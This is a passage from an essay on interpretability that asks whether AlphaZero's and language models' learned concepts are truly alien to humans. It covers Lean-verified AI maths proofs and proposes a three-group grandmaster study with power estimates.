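The finding doesn't show that networks have concepts foreign to people, because brevity is a familiar idea and only its label was odd. Even the label may not be very odd, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that it should be short. The researchers called the word machine-only because it surprised them, but asking a hundred people what it means would be a better test.

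Another of their concepts, which has no everyday name, is an answer that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. With a new word trained to mean this, 67% of Gemma's answers fit the concept, compared with 28% when Gemma instead saw five examples in its instructions. Gemma's difficulty with the examples therefore didn't mean it couldn't learn the concept. The same may be true of the grandmasters, who had four examples of each concept.

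AlphaZero has no vocabulary to add words to, but Kim and colleagues imagine a version built on a language model that could discuss a concept called "super_chess_37", set puzzles on it and answer questions. Hewitt and colleagues' check on synonyms doesn't need such a model. Researchers could give Schut and colleagues' rough description of the concept behind 9.Bg5 to strong players who have never seen the puzzles, and compare their puzzle scores with those of players who got no description. If the description didn't help, it probably left out what matters about the concept.

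### Correct before anyone understands it

Nobody can prove a chess concept sound, but in mathematics a computer can check a machine's result before any person understands it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

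Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The rest depend on human readers to check them. The article also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

A proof that passes Lean is correct even if no one can learn from it, so people's failure to understand it is no reason to suspect noise. But passing Lean doesn't show that the result is new or important, as Techno-Science points out. Scientific American describes a result from Astra, another OpenAI model, whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". By Schut and colleagues' definition, a new connection between known ideas can still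 belong to M−H.

People come to understand the work later, if at all. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said that publishing the manuscripts was only the start of the process, and that people need time to fit the work into what they already know.

A proof isn't a concept either, because it establishes one statement, while a concept should help with others. Researchers could look for concepts among the definitions a model invents while proving theorems. They would give one of these definitions to a different proving program and see whether it then proves more theorems, or finds shorter proofs, on problems not used in the original work. This would test machine teachability with an exact standard of correctness. If mathematicians still couldn't understand a definition that passed this test, it would be a much better candidate for an alien concept than anything the AlphaZero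 study found.

### The missing study

The tests above can't show what people can learn, so they can't replace a larger study with grandmasters, but they could make its results easier to interpret. In such a study, three groups of players would each learn from different material.

- The **accepted group** would study prototypes of concepts that had passed both machine filters.
- The **rejected group** would study prototypes of candidates that the machine teachability filter had removed.
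- The **random group** would study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the control students did.

The accepted and rejected groups would then solve new puzzles on what they had studied. Half of the random group would solve the accepted group's puzzles, and the other half would solve the rejected group's. The random group's gains would measure how much general familiarity with AlphaZero helps, which the original study couldn't separate from the effect of learning a concept.

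The filter may have removed many of the rejected candidates because AlphaZero learned them early or because they fitted only one position. The study should therefore use only those that a student network tried and failed to learn and that have enough prototypes for teaching and testing. They should also pass the causal tests, meaning that amplifying or removing the vector changes AlphaZero's moves more than doing the same with a random direction. The number that pass would be informative even before any grandmaster took part.

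Half of the players in each group would solve puzzle set A before the teaching and set B after it, and the other half would do the reverse. If B were ten points easier, the first half's gain would appear ten points too large and the second half's ten points too small, so the errors would cancel in the average.

Three players should study each concept. By the earlier estimates for four puzzles per phase, a player's score rises 36% of the time without learning and 76% of the time with it. The chance that no player's score rises is therefore 26% if none of the three learned the concept and 1.4% if all of them did, a ratio of about 19. With a single player the ratio is less than 3. Three players who all miss AlphaZero's moves beforehand would also be better evidence than one player who does that the idea isn't common knowledge among grandmasters.

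Each player would have ten hours of teaching over two weeks. They could play moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, as Schut and colleagues suggest for future work. The positions would come in labelled groups, with a warning that the positions in some groups might have nothing in common. The markers would not know which group a player was in or which phase an answer came from. They would score each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning, as in the study of Go professionals, so an equally good alternative would lose no marks. Three months later, the players would solve a third set of puzzles.

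The necessary size depends on how large the effects are. Suppose that players start at 25%, that familiarity with AlphaZero's style raises them to 35%, and that learning a concept raises them to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 35% and 50%, researchers need about 170 answers on each side of the comparison. The original study had 51 answers after the teaching in total. At 12 puzzles each, this means 14 players in the accepted group, 14 in the rejected group and 28 in the random group. (Answers from one player tend to resemble each other, so the true number is probably higher.)

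Using the same illustrative scores, the main views predict the following.

| View | Rejected candidates that pass the causal tests | Accepted group | Rejected group | Random group | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players learn new concepts, and the filter removed only noise | Few | 50% | 35% | 35% | Accepted group still ahead |
| The filter also removed concepts that people can't learn | Many | 50% | 35% | 35% | Accepted group still ahead |
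| The filter removed concepts that people could have learned | Many | 50% | Between 35% and 50% | 35% | Accepted and rejected groups ahead |
| Players learn only AlphaZero's general style | Few or many | 35% | 35% | 35% | No difference between groups |

The first two views predict the same scores for every group of grandmasters. Only the causal tests separate them, because a candidate that affects AlphaZero's moves is unlikely to be noise. Adding more players to the original study would therefore not settle the dispute about alien concepts.

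The second row would not prove that the rejected concepts are alien, since ten hours is still short and a different course might succeed. The third row would be easier to interpret, because if even a few players learned concepts that no student network could, the machine filter would have been excluding knowledge that people can use.

The delayed test would help most if every group improved. Players who had adopted AlphaZero's style only for the test would probably fall back towards 25%, while players who had changed how they think about chess should keep some of their gain.

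With two hours for each test and ten for the teaching, the 56 players would spend about 900 hours on the study, compared with 20 hours in the original. Researchers could reduce this by leaving out the rejected group at first. Comparing the accepted and random groups would show whether the grandmasters' gains depended on the concepts at all. If they didn't, there would be little point in asking which concepts the filter had removed.
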